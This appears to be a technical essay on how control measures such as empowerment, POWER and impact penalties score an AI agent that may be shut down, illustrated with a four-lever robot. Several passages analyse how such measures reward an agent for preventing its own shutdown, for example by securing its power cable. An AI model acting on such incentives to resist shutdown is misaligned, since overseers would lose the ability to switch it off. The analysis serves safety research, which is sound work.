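# Defining an AI system's control when its own continued existence is uncertain

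## How control is measured, and three ways an agent can be absent

A measure of control is a number for how far an agent's available choices can determine what happens. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several such measures, some to give machines a general-purpose motive and some for safety. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want a measure both for recognising an AI system that is amassing power and for tracking the power that people keep.

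If a warehouse robot stays on from noon to five o'clock, it can sort parcels, fetch a pallet, block a doorway or stand still, and each choice will leave the warehouse in a different state. But a supervisor may switch it off at one. A measure of the robot's control over the afternoon has to record something for the futures in which the robot is off, and published measures record different things. Few of the papers that define these measures discuss the choice, so readers usually have to infer it from how the formulas treat death or shutdown.

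### Agents, policies and states

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the two as the same thing, defining an agent as a function from the whole history of past actions and observations to the next action. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a policy belongs to a particular decision and maps whatever the decision-maker can see at that point, plus some private randomness, to a choice. The distinction between agent and policy matters when a machine loses power, because the machine stops running but its policy remains well defined, and another machine could follow it.

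A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that also knowing the past would not improve a forecast. The agent's actions and chance together determine the next state. An absorbing state is one the agent cannot leave, whatever it does. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls this a terminal state and notes that models often represent shutdown this way. In its Pac-Man example, the game stays on the "game over" screen forever after a ghost catches the player. A robot idling in the middle of a room is not in an absorbing state, because only some of its actions keep it there and others would move it elsewhere.

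The last piece of vocabulary is conditional probability, the probability of one event given another. To find it, keep only the cases in which the second event happens and ask in what share of them the first happens too:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose that over a hundred afternoons the supervisor switches the warehouse robot off early on twenty. The robot finishes its sorting on forty of the eighty afternoons when it stays on, and on none of the others. The probability that it finishes is 40 per cent, but the probability that it finishes given that it stays on is 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, and much of the dispute about control under threat of shutdown is over which kind of figure a measure should use.

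Control also requires a direction of influence, which a conditional probability does not supply. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision can change how many students attend but not how many are ill, although illness also affects attendance. On their account, a decision can control only what is causally downstream of it. In an Alignment Forum essay, tsvibt (2022) ties control less closely to causes, arguing that "my desire for ice cream is controlling where I'm walking" is sometimes an explanation of the walk, and that explanations need not be causal. tsvibt admits at the start of the essay to being unable to define control, or even to point at it except with a cloud of related words.

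### Control in bits

Information theory gives the more formal measures their unit. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, build up to it from entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

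I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known.

For example, a box might have a left button that lights a left lamp and a right button that lights a right lamp. If someone presses the two equally often, an onlooker who cannot see the buttons can only guess which lamp will light, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Seeing the buttons removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the person presses left three times in four, H(Y) and the mutual information both drop to about 0.81 bits. If the person always presses left, the lamp is fully predictable without seeing the buttons, so the mutual information is zero.

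The box has not changed between these cases. Channel capacity removes the user's habits from the calculation by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce:

C = max I(X; Y), over all probability distributions p(x) for the choice.

The box has a capacity of 1 bit whoever sits in front of it. Faulty wiring lowers the capacity. If the wrong lamp comes on one time in ten, an onlooker who knows which button was pressed still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits. If the wrong lamp comes on half the time, the buttons make no difference and the capacity is zero. More options raise the capacity. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent on a grid with four moves, each leading reliably to a different square, which has a capacity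 of 2 bits.

If the box is rewired so that the wrong lamp comes on every time, the capacity returns to a full bit, because the lamp still depends entirely on the button. But a user who wants the left lamp and does not know about the wiring will never get it. Capacity measures how much the outcome depends on the choice, not whether the chooser gets what it wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for human goals. If an interface is rewired so that every goal yields the wrong outcome, an observer can learn just as much from events about which goal the person was pursuing, but the person's chance of attaining any goal falls to zero.

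Observed probabilities can also mislead when an action and an outcome share a cause, because the two then carry information about each other even if neither influences the other. Salge and colleagues therefore define the relevant channel by intervention, using the probabilities of the outcomes that follow when the action is set from outside.

### Control an agent has and influence it exercises

The person who always presses the left button exercises no influence in the information-theoretic sense, because the lamp never varies, but could have pressed the other button at any time. Capacity measures what could have happened. Salge and colleagues state that the maximisation assumes a controller free to act, and that the agent need not go on to make the choices that achieve the maximum.

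*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from its current position, from effective empowerment, the influence it has when it behaves in a particular way. For example, a hiker on a peak with trails down every side has a great deal of potential empowerment, which becomes effective when the hiker sets off down one of them. In a simulated world of blocks described in the 2014 paper by Salge and colleagues, an agent that cannot climb usually stays on the surface, because digging down would trap it. Its empowerment score still includes the places it could reach by digging, even though the same score steers it away from digging.

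*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, computed from how the environment really behaves, from subjective empowerment, computed from what the agent believes about the environment. The difference matters when the agent can be shut down. An agent that does not know about the supervisor's switch may assume it has a full afternoon of options, even though the supervisor will switch it off early on some afternoons.

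Three families of measure recur in the literature. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces the term to Klyubin and colleagues, who in 2005 described it as "how much control or influence" an agent has. POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is the reward an agent could attain from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions, or goals. An impact measure scores how much an agent changes the world relative to a comparison world, called the baseline in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018).

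Empowerment (in its potential form) and POWER measure what an agent could do, while an impact measure usually scores what it does. A robot that is free to go anywhere in a warehouse but stands still all afternoon may score high on empowerment and POWER and close to zero on an impact measure.

### Shut down partway, at risk of shutdown, never started

An agent can be missing from a future in three ways, and each creates its own difficulty for a measure of control.

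**Shut down partway.** The robot works for an hour and then loses power for good, so the measure needs a rule for the remaining hours. Martin and colleagues describe two. In one, observations stop arriving, and actions stop too because their agent is a function that needs a latest observation to return an action. In the other, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives the same observation for ever, whatever it does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who score behaviour over a fixed number of steps, extend any run that ends early by repeating the absorbing state for the remaining steps.

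All of this concerns the period after shutdown, when the agent does nothing. In the block world, an agent that touches lava dies and its later commands to move produce no movement, so its empowerment falls to zero. The effects of what it did before shutdown are harder to classify. In the same world, agents that were able to climb built staircases, and Salge and colleagues observe that a second agent with a similar body could use a staircase the first one left. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. If the agent is switched off in between, the vase still breaks. Their penalty takes into account what will happen further along the belt, so that it includes such delayed effects.

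Empowerment has a particular problem here because its channel runs from the agent's actions to the agent's own sensor. If the robot turns on a lamp and then loses power, the lamp stays on but the robot never observes it. Early work on empowerment treated the sensor as covering the whole state of the world. Under that definition, the lamp could still count if the measure continues to include the state of the world after the robot stops recording.

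**At risk of shutdown.** The robot is still running. A measure of its control can include the futures with a shutdown, which lowers the score, or exclude them and score only the rest. Either way, the measure needs a probability of shutdown. One estimate can come from the agent's model of its environment, which may give the possible next observations a total probability of less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount, called the semimeasure loss, as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

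Ji and colleagues discount the future by a factor γ per step and interpret the discount as a random stopping time. With γ at 0.99, the stop comes after about a hundred steps on average. The stopping time is the time at which the agent's state is measured. Nothing in the definition represents an agent that no longer exists, so reading the discount as a chance of shutdown would add an assumption.

**Never started.** If nobody switches the robot on, it has no history and makes no choices, so there is nothing to pad or weight. A measure instead needs an account of how the world would have gone without the robot. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, and compares the world given that the signal arrived with the world given that it did not. This works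 even if the robot is almost certain to start, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is, as long as that likelihood is above zero.

The never-started world still differs from an ordinary afternoon without the robot because, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, people who saw the start fail would probably doubt their own estimates and try again. It is also not quite the same as a world with an idle robot. Krakovna and colleagues assume a "do nothing" action that has the same effect as being turned off for that step. This assumption is convenient and often harmless, but in a real warehouse, staff walk around an idle robot and may wait for it to do its job.

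### The lever machine

A robot with four levers and four lamps can illustrate all of these questions. Each lever lights only its own lamp, and the robot chooses exactly one to pull. With probability one half, a supervisor cuts the power before the robot can pull any lever, and every lamp stays dark. Nothing the robot can do, including its choice of lever, changes the chance of a cut. In Carey and colleagues' terms, the lamps are downstream of the robot's choice, but the power cut is not.

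Whenever the robot gets to act, it completely determines which lamp comes on, but on half of all occasions no choice open to it would have made any difference. Anyone who knows how the machine works would accept both statements, so people who arrive at different numbers for the robot's control must be using different definitions. Looking at the lamps can't show which definition is right, because a dark row looks the same whether the supervisor cut the power or nobody ever installed a robot.

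Four positions are available:

- Count the robot's absence as an outcome. This gives an unconditional measure, computed over all futures, with the dark row as one more thing that can happen.
- Leave the absence out. This gives a survival-conditioned measure, computed only over the occasions when the power stays on.
- Compare what happens with the never-started world, where the lamps are dark in any case.
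- Credit the control to the policy, on the ground that the rule for choosing a lever may be at work elsewhere, for instance in another copy of the robot, even when this copy has no power.

Most of these positions follow from definitions adopted for other purposes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues commit to a version of the first in a single line about padding, without arguing for it. The closest thing to the second position in Martin and colleagues' paper is a standard formula that rescales a model's probabilities to add up to one. In effect it conditions on there being a next observation, but they present it as a technical device and draw no conclusion about control. Armstrong and Levinstein choose their comparison world openly, calling it the "most natural" alternative, but they use it to define low impact. The fourth position has the least support in these works, because tsvibt's remark that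 explanations of control need not be causal allows for it but does not argue for it.

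## Shutdown counted as one more outcome

The simplest rule is to count being off as one more state and score it with the same formula as every other state. Suppose the warehouse robot is low on charge at three o'clock and can drive to its charger or carry on sorting. Its choice determines whether it is still running at four, just as it determines where a pallet ends up. A measure that excluded every future with a flat battery would not capture this effect, because the robot is running in all the remaining futures, whatever it chose.

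Shutdown is also the lowest point on a scale of control. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one, and a poker player's options shrink as their chips run down, until they have no chips and leave the game. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes absorbing states as the limiting case of changes that get harder to undo and leave fewer futures open. If a robot loses its wheels, then its arm and finally its power, its control falls with each loss. A measure that counts the off state as an outcome gives the robot its lowest score when the power goes, without a separate rule for shutdown.

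The rule also suits people who have to plan around the robot. A supervisor estimating how much the state of the warehouse tonight will depend on the robot's choices has to allow for the chance that the robot will be off this afternoon.

### Why a dead agent scores zero bits

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings:

E(r) = max I(A; Y), over all probability distributions p(a).

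Here r is the present state of the world, A is the agent's next n actions, and Y is its sensor reading after the last one. Salge and colleagues mostly consider sequences that the agent fixes in advance, without reacting to what it sees on the way. If every sequence has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. An early demonstration used a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent could move in four directions or stand still. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences, but many of them end on the same square, and empowerment depends only on how many different squares they end on.

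In an absorbing state, every action sequence leads to the same single reading, so control is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This result doesn't require a separate rule about death.

Salge and colleagues go further and treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death from the agent's point of view. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that an absorbing state is sufficient for zero empowerment. Their claim is safer, because a robot can also have zero empowerment while it is running. If someone bolts it to the floor and disconnects its arm, none of its commands will change anything it senses. Its empowerment is then the same as that of a robot that is switched off, which seems right for a measure of control.

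*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the third of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. A robot that seeks states with high empowerment will tend to avoid states in which it has none, such as shutdown, so it protects itself without having to understand the words of the law.

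An agent's empowerment is zero once it is dead, but this does not penalize the act of dying. Suppose an agent has four actions at every step, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. It can reach 4 states in one step and 16 in two, so its empowerment is 2 bits over one step and 4 bits over two. If one of the first four actions is fatal, the agent can still reach 4 different states in one step, because death counts as one of them, and its one-step empowerment is still 2 bits. Its two-step empowerment falls to 3.70 bits, because it can reach only 12 living states and the dead one.

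If the fatal action is instead an extra, fifth option, the agent can reach five states in one step, and its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32. Over two steps the gain shrinks to 0.09 bits, but it never becomes a loss. Counting shutdown as one more outcome therefore implies that a self-destruct button that the agent need not press adds to its empowerment.

### Control over survival, and control while alive

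The score can be split into a part that comes from influencing survival and a part that comes from everything else. Let A be the action and Y the outcome, and let S be 1 if the agent is still running and 0 if it is not. Assume for now that every shutdown gives the same outcome, and that this outcome differs from every outcome in which the agent is still running.

Anyone who sees Y then knows S as well, so adding S to the outcome supplies no new information:

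I(A; Y) = I(A; Y, S).

The chain rule of information theory splits the right-hand side into what the action reveals about survival and what it reveals about the outcome once survival is known:

I(A; Y, S) = I(A; S) + I(A; Y | S).

The last term is an average over the two values of S:

I(A; Y | S) = P(S=1) I(A; Y | S=1) + P(S=0) I(A; Y | S=0).

With only one dead outcome, nothing about Y remains uncertain when S is 0, so the final piece is zero. What is left is

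I(A; Y) = I(A; S) + P(S=1) I(A; Y | S=1).

The first term is control over survival. The second is the control the agent has while alive, multiplied by its chance of being alive.

On the lever machine, the choice of lever has no effect on the power cut, so the first term is zero. When the power stays on, the lever determines which of four lamps comes on, which is worth 2 bits if the robot uses all the levers equally often. The power stays on half the time, so the machine scores 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 bit. This means an operator using the levers to send messages to someone watching the lamps could transmit about a thousand bits in a thousand runs, and no code would do better.

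Changing the machine changes the balance between the two terms.

| Machine | Control over survival | Survival-weighted control while alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levers, one-half chance of a power cut | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 bit |
| No levers, only a choice between staying on and switching off | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 bit |
| Four levers and an off switch, no power cuts | 0.72 | 1.60 | 2.32 bits |
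| Four levers, one-half chance of a power cut, and a fifth option that secures the cable | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.58 bits |

In the last machine, the robot can spend its turn securing its power cable, which guarantees that it stays on but lights no lamp. This extra option raises the score from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. An unconditional measure therefore registers the ability to prevent a shutdown, as its supporters would want.

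The second machine's total is harder to defend, because a robot that can only switch itself off gets the same total as one that can light any of four lamps on half of all occasions. The first term also doesn't distinguish between preventing shutdown and causing it. It would be 1 bit for a button that always saves the robot from otherwise certain shutdown and 1 bit for a button that always shuts it down.

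When actions affect survival, control while alive must be calculated from the mix of actions in the cases where the agent survives, which may differ from the mix it started with. Empowerment is the maximum of the total, so the agent cannot choose a separate mix of actions to maximise each term. In the example of the machine with the cable, securing the cable a third of the time gives the highest total, but securing it more often gives the most control over survival alone.

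On the lever machine, knowing in advance whether the power will be cut does not change the robot's average empowerment. The informed robot has 2 bits on half of all occasions and none on the rest, which averages to 1 bit, the same as the uninformed robot has. In other cases, knowing the state of the world can make a large difference. If a hidden coin toss decides whether two levers light their own lamps or each other's, a robot that cannot see the coin has zero empowerment and a robot that can has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues cite a 2010 work by Capdepuy for the general result that an agent's average empowerment when it knows the state of the world is at least as large as when it does not.

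### POWER and the half point for being off

POWER applies the same rule to shutdown but gives the off state a different number. Turner and colleagues define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent could expect starting from state s, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. E is the average over randomly drawn reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor at the front converts the total into something like a reward per step, so the score stays finite as γ approaches 1.

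Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays off and collects the off state's reward, x, at every step. Its discounted total is x / (1 − γ). Subtracting the first x leaves xγ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the front factor, (1 − γ) / γ, leaves x. The average of x is ½, so the off state has a POWER of ½ at any discount.

An agent that is still running does better because it can choose its state. If it can move to any of k states and stay there, it will go to the one with the highest reward, and the highest of k uniform draws averages k / (k + 1). That average is 2/3 for two states, as in Turner and colleagues' worked example, and 4/5 for four.

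Suppose a lamp in the lever machine stays lit for good once the robot lights it. The robot pulls the lever for the lamp with the highest reward. Half the time it lights that lamp, and half the time the robot ends up off. These outcomes are worth 0.8 and 0.5 on average, so the robot's POWER is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The ½ for being off is the average reward, which a robot gets by luck. It does not mean that a switched-off robot has half of some maximum amount of control. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents that do not act optimally, and in that version an agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random also scores the average reward. If the rewards ran from −1 to 1 instead, the off state would score 0, the lever machine 0.3 and the same machine with reliable power 0.6. The survival weighting is easier to see on that scale because a one-half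 chance of a power cut halves the score.

The choice of reward functions matters more than the choice of scale. If only the off state is rewarded, it has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states by counting how many rearrangements of the rewards favour each one, and their theorems about when agents tend to avoid shutdown rely on these counts.

In an appendix, they compare POWER with empowerment and prefer POWER. Measuring empowerment requires choosing a number of steps, and they consider that choice arbitrary. In one small environment they construct, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER does. They also construct a pair of environments in which two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop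 and a later stop independently, which gives it more control over its path. POWER ranks the two states correctly for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment might handle these cases if it used the capacity from actions to whole trajectories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it over trajectories and let the agent react to what it observes along the way. But none of the examples in the appendix depends on shutdown. The off state is an ordinary state under both empowerment and POWER, and its values differ only because empowerment counts distinguishable effects and POWER counts reward.

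A third scale has no floor at all. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham called individual power, which they use for people. It starts from the probability C that the person would attain each goal g if pursuing it, and combines these probabilities as

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where a larger ζ favours reliable attainment of a few goals over a modest chance at many. If the same formula is applied to the lever robot, with one goal per lamp and ζ equal to 1, the lever machine scores log₂(4 × ½) = 1 bit, as it did under empowerment. A robot that is off can attain none of the goals, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

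Heitzig and Potham avoid this result by requiring that every state satisfy some goal, which keeps the score at zero or above. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement and allow a score of minus infinity. This causes no problem when they score a single starting state, but averaging the score over all the states a robot passes through would give minus infinity if there were any chance of shutdown. Under this measure, the value of being off depends on whether the listed goals include one that being off would satisfy.

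### Effects that outlast the agent

So far there has been only one dead outcome. Suppose instead that the supervisor still cuts the robot's power half the time, but just after it has pulled a lever, and that the lamps have their own power supply. The chosen lamp now comes on every time, and someone who walks in later will find it lit whether or not the robot is running.

The last piece of the decomposition is then no longer zero:

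I(A; Y) = I(A; S) + P(S=1) I(A; Y | S=1) + P(S=0) I(A; Y | S=0).

If Y records both the lamps and whether the robot is on, the terms are 0, ½ × 2 and ½ × 2, for a total of 2 bits. The shutdown no longer reduces the score, because it comes too late to affect the lamps.

Standard empowerment would still be 1 bit, because the robot's dead sensor gives the same reading whichever lamp is on. This is deliberate, since Salge and Polani describe empowerment as control over the part of the world that the agent can perceive, and want a robot to be able to compute it from its own sensor data. An agent choosing what to do next may have little use for effects it will never observe, but a supervisor needs to know about them. If a robot locks the warehouse doors and then loses power, the doors stay locked, so the supervisor's measure should be based on a sensor that still detects them.

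Christov-Moore and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that a state is absorbing relative to an agent. People may be able to repair the machine, but from the agent's perspective, it can no longer act or recover.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* supplies part of what a supervisor would need. Earlier definitions tied the actions and the observations to a shared stretch of time. The paper lets them have separate windows:

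E = max I(A from step a to step b → O from step c to step d).

The maximum is over the agents under consideration. The arrow stands for information that passes from actions to observations made at the same step or later, so the score is zero if the whole action window comes after the observation window. The original 2005 definition and a later one that allows for feedback are both special cases. Separate windows make it possible to measure how much a robot's actions in steps 1 to 3 affect what happens in steps 4 to 10, after its shutdown.

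The definition counts only information that earlier observations have not already supplied, which matters for lasting effects. If a wall camera recorded the lit lamp at step 3, the same lamp at step 4 adds nothing, so it would score zero in a window that opens at step 4. A timer that the robot set at step 3 to light a lamp at step 6 would count in full. To capture everything the robot leaves behind, the observation window has to open when the robot starts acting and stay open after it stops.

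The dead sensor is still a problem after the windows are chosen, because observations in this framework are signals that the environment sends to the agent. Solving it requires replacing those observations with a record that continues after the shutdown, such as the wall camera or the state of the world, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use. Repeating the absorbing state after an early ending keeps the lamps in the record if the model has a separate off state for each lit lamp, but if it has a single state called "off", the lamps disappear from the record at shutdown.

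In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, different deaths lead to different absorbing states, because the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game. Whether shutdowns share a single state also affects POWER. The lever machine with the late power cut has a POWER of about 0.71 if each lamp has its own off state with its own random reward, compared with 0.65 if every shutdown leads to the same state.

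When the robot acts over several rounds, the result also depends on when the lamps are read. Suppose the original lever machine runs for three rounds, the supervisor has a one-half chance of cutting the power for good before each round, and the lamps go out between rounds. The robot reaches the third round one time in eight, so a measure based only on the final lamps gives ⅛ × 2 = 0.25 bits. A measure based on the lamps in all three rounds gives (½ + ¼ + ⅛) × 2 = 1.75 bits. Both count shutdown as an outcome, but the second is seven times larger because it includes what the robot did in the first two rounds.

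### Maximum occupancy and the disorder of death

Empowerment gets its zero for death from the definition of the channel. Another theory of motivation gets a zero from the way it models death, and this has drawn an objection. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to keep their future as varied as possible. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is the expected sum, over all future steps, of

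γᵗ × [α H(action) + β H(next state)].

H is entropy, γ is a discount factor, and α and β weight the variety of the agent's actions and the unpredictability of their results. In a death state, the only action is to stay, and the next state is certain. Both entropies therefore remain zero forever, which gives the agent a reason to avoid death without being instructed to survive.

In one experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put agents in a simulated arena of four rooms, each with a little food in a corner. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent without energy could not move. The agent that followed the principle built up its reserves, visited all four rooms and, when its energy ran low, went to the food with little or no variation. An agent that maximised food mostly stayed near one source, and an agent that moved at random ran out of energy before it had explored much of the arena.

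The principle does not strictly measure control. With α at 1, β at 0 and no discount, the lever machine offers 2 bits of action entropy when the power is on and none when it is off, so its value is 1 bit, the same as its empowerment. If someone disconnected all four levers from their lamps, the empowerment would fall to zero, but the value would still be 1 bit because the robot could still vary which lever it pulled. Raising β to 1 adds another bit to the value for the uncertainty about the power cut, which the robot cannot influence.

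In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that a death state with zero entropy is plausible only in simple models. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, which increases disorder. An agent that sought only entropy should therefore find death attractive. Kiefer concludes that the agents in the experiments avoid death only because the model has already divided the world into the agent's actions and the states they act on, and that this division amounts to a hidden requirement to stay in existence.

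The objection's strength depends on β. Suppose a dead robot's parts drift at random among sixteen arrangements, while a live robot has four actions with predictable results. With both weights at 1, death scores 4 bits per step and life scores 2. With β at 0, death scores 0 however much the parts drift, because a dead robot doesn't choose actions. Kiefer acknowledges that the published experiments used β = 0 by default.

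Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did test a case with β above zero that resembles a disordered death. They made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it tried to do. Agents were more attracted to this room as β increased, although at some discounts they avoided it because their objective also counted the future beyond it. A state in which actions have no predictable effect can therefore attract an agent of this kind, as Kiefer's argument suggests.

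Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) largely accept the point in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*. They extend the principle to agents that cannot see whether food is available, and they set the value of every state without energy to zero as a boundary condition. They cite Kiefer's view that the survival constraint is implicit in maximum occupancy and explicit in active inference, a rival theory in which the modeller specifies which states the agent prefers. They add the constraint to their active inference agent by hand, by giving it a low preference for running out of energy. The value of the end state also matters for this agent, because it determines how the agent trades exploration against caution.

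Whether a value of zero makes death good or bad for an agent also depends on the values of living states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a variant that scores actions by how closely they follow a default policy. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, a live robot scores zero when it does so and less than zero when it does anything else, such as heading straight for food. A dead robot has only one action and always takes it, so it scores zero. Death has the same value as before, but zero is now the highest possible score instead of the lowest. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject the variant for a related reason: it gives agents no preference for states with many available actions. Martin and colleagues study universal agents whose death counts as zero reward, and how those agents value death likewise depends on the scale of living rewards.

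Kiefer's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a drive for variety is enough to explain why agents avoid death. Modellers who set death's value by convention build the avoidance into their models, so they should defend the convention on other grounds.

It does not carry over to empowerment. If the dead lever robot's parts drift among sixteen arrangements, or sixteen million, the drift does not depend on which lever the robot chose. I(A; Y | S=0) is still zero, and empowerment is still 1 bit. POWER is also unaffected, because a random walk through states with random rewards earns the average reward, ½. The drift would add to either score only if the robot's earlier actions had shaped it, for example by determining where the parts came to rest. It would then be a lasting effect of those actions, like any other.

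## Control measured only where the agent survives

The measures in the previous section all score a dead agent, though they assign different scores. A measure could instead leave a dead agent unscored. Zero is an accurate score for the robot bolted to the floor, because its commands have no effect. A robot that is off issues no commands, so there are no effects to measure.

Medical statisticians draw the same distinction. In *Causal Inference for All*, Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026) consider patients who die partway through a trial. They regard these patients' quality-of-life scores at the end of the trial as arguably undefined, which is different from missing. A missing score exists but nobody recorded it, as when a patient skips an appointment. Rubin (2006) gives an example without deaths in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*. A job-training programme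 may affect wages, but only people with jobs have a wage. Perhaps a robot without power likewise has an undefined degree of control, rather than a degree of zero.

Leaving absence out also has a practical justification. Suppose the levers on the lever machine open four valves in a chemical plant. The unconditional measure gives the machine 1 bit, the same as a robot with two levers and reliable power. But an operator standing next to the machine while the power is on needs to know that it can open any of the four valves, even if the power was cut yesterday. Similarly, a robot that its supervisor keeps switched off on most days could score close to zero on the unconditional measure and still have unrestricted control of the plant whenever it is on.

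A single low score over all futures also doesn't show whether the agent is unlikely to survive or has little control while it does. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*, describe the same problem in trials that record a zero for every patient who dies. The result is a legitimate causal effect, but it combines the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome the researchers set out to study. Reporting survival and control separately avoids this problem. For the lever machine, we would report a one-half chance of running and 2 bits of control while running.

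### Survival-conditioned empowerment

Survival-conditioned empowerment applies the usual formula to the surviving futures alone:

E_S = max I(A; Y | S=1), over all probability distributions p(a).

Control measured only where the agent survives is the "control while alive" term from the earlier decomposition, but it is not weighted by the chance of being alive, and the mix of actions is chosen to maximise that term alone. The symbols have the same meanings as before, with S equal to 1 if the agent is still running when Y occurs. None of the works on empowerment discussed so far defines this quantity, although it uses only their standard parts.

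The lever machine scores the full 2 bits it has while the power is on. The robot whose only choice is to stay on or switch off scores 0, because it stayed on in every surviving run and so nothing varies among them. Leaving out the runs in which the agent is absent therefore raises the lever machine's score and lowers the robot's.

| Machine | All futures | Surviving futures only |
|---|---|---|
| Four levers, one-half chance of a power cut | 1.00 bit | 2.00 bits |
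| No levers, only a choice between staying on and switching off | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Four levers and an off switch, no power cuts | 2.32 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Four levers, one-half chance of a power cut, and a fifth option that secures the cable | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Four levers, one-half chance of a power cut, and a fifth option that secures the cable and lights the first lamp | 1.45 bits | 2.00 bits |

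The last two rows show how the conditioned measure treats self-protection. Securing the cable raises the score to 2.32 bits only because it adds a fifth observable outcome in which the robot survives, with the robot running beside a dark row of lamps. If the same action also lights the first lamp, it adds no new outcome and the score stays at 2 bits, even though the robot can now guarantee its own power.

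Measuring control only where the agent survives removes the link to survival that empowerment was meant to provide. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), researchers developed empowerment while looking for a quantity that an organism could compute from its immediate situation and that would help it survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect an agent with more empowerment to be better at avoiding death, because it has more ways out of a dangerous state. An agent that maximised the conditioned version would prefer four lamps and a failing battery to three lamps and a sound battery. A designer who wants an agent to be neutral about how long it runs might welcome this, but researchers could no longer use the measure to explain why organisms stay alive.

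### Why the odds of survival drop out

The preference for four lamps and a failing battery does not depend on how bad the battery is. Write s(a) for the chance of surviving action a. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities p(a), the share of survivors that took action a is

q(a) = p(a) s(a) / Σ p(b) s(b).

The maximisation can use any action distribution p. Choosing each action with probability proportional to q(a) / s(a) produces the mix q among the survivors, because dangerous actions are chosen more often by exactly enough to make up for the deaths they cause. Every mix of survivable actions is therefore available, whatever their survival probabilities, and E_S is the ordinary channel capacity from those actions to what the survivors observe.

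For example, suppose the supervisor never cuts the power, and three of the four levers are safe, but the fourth destroys the robot in all but one of every million pulls. When the robot survives that pull, the fourth lamp lights. The machine's conditioned score is the full 2 bits. The mix of pulls that gives this score uses the fourth lever about 999,997 times in a million runs, and the robot survives about four of those million runs, one for each lamp. If the fourth lever becomes fatal every time, its chance of survival drops by only one in a million, but the score falls by 0.42 bits, to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

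The same jump occurs when every lever is equally risky. If the lever machine has power with probability s, the unconditional measure is 2s bits, which falls smoothly to zero as s does. The conditioned measure stays at 2 bits for every s above zero and is undefined at s = 0, because the agent never survives.

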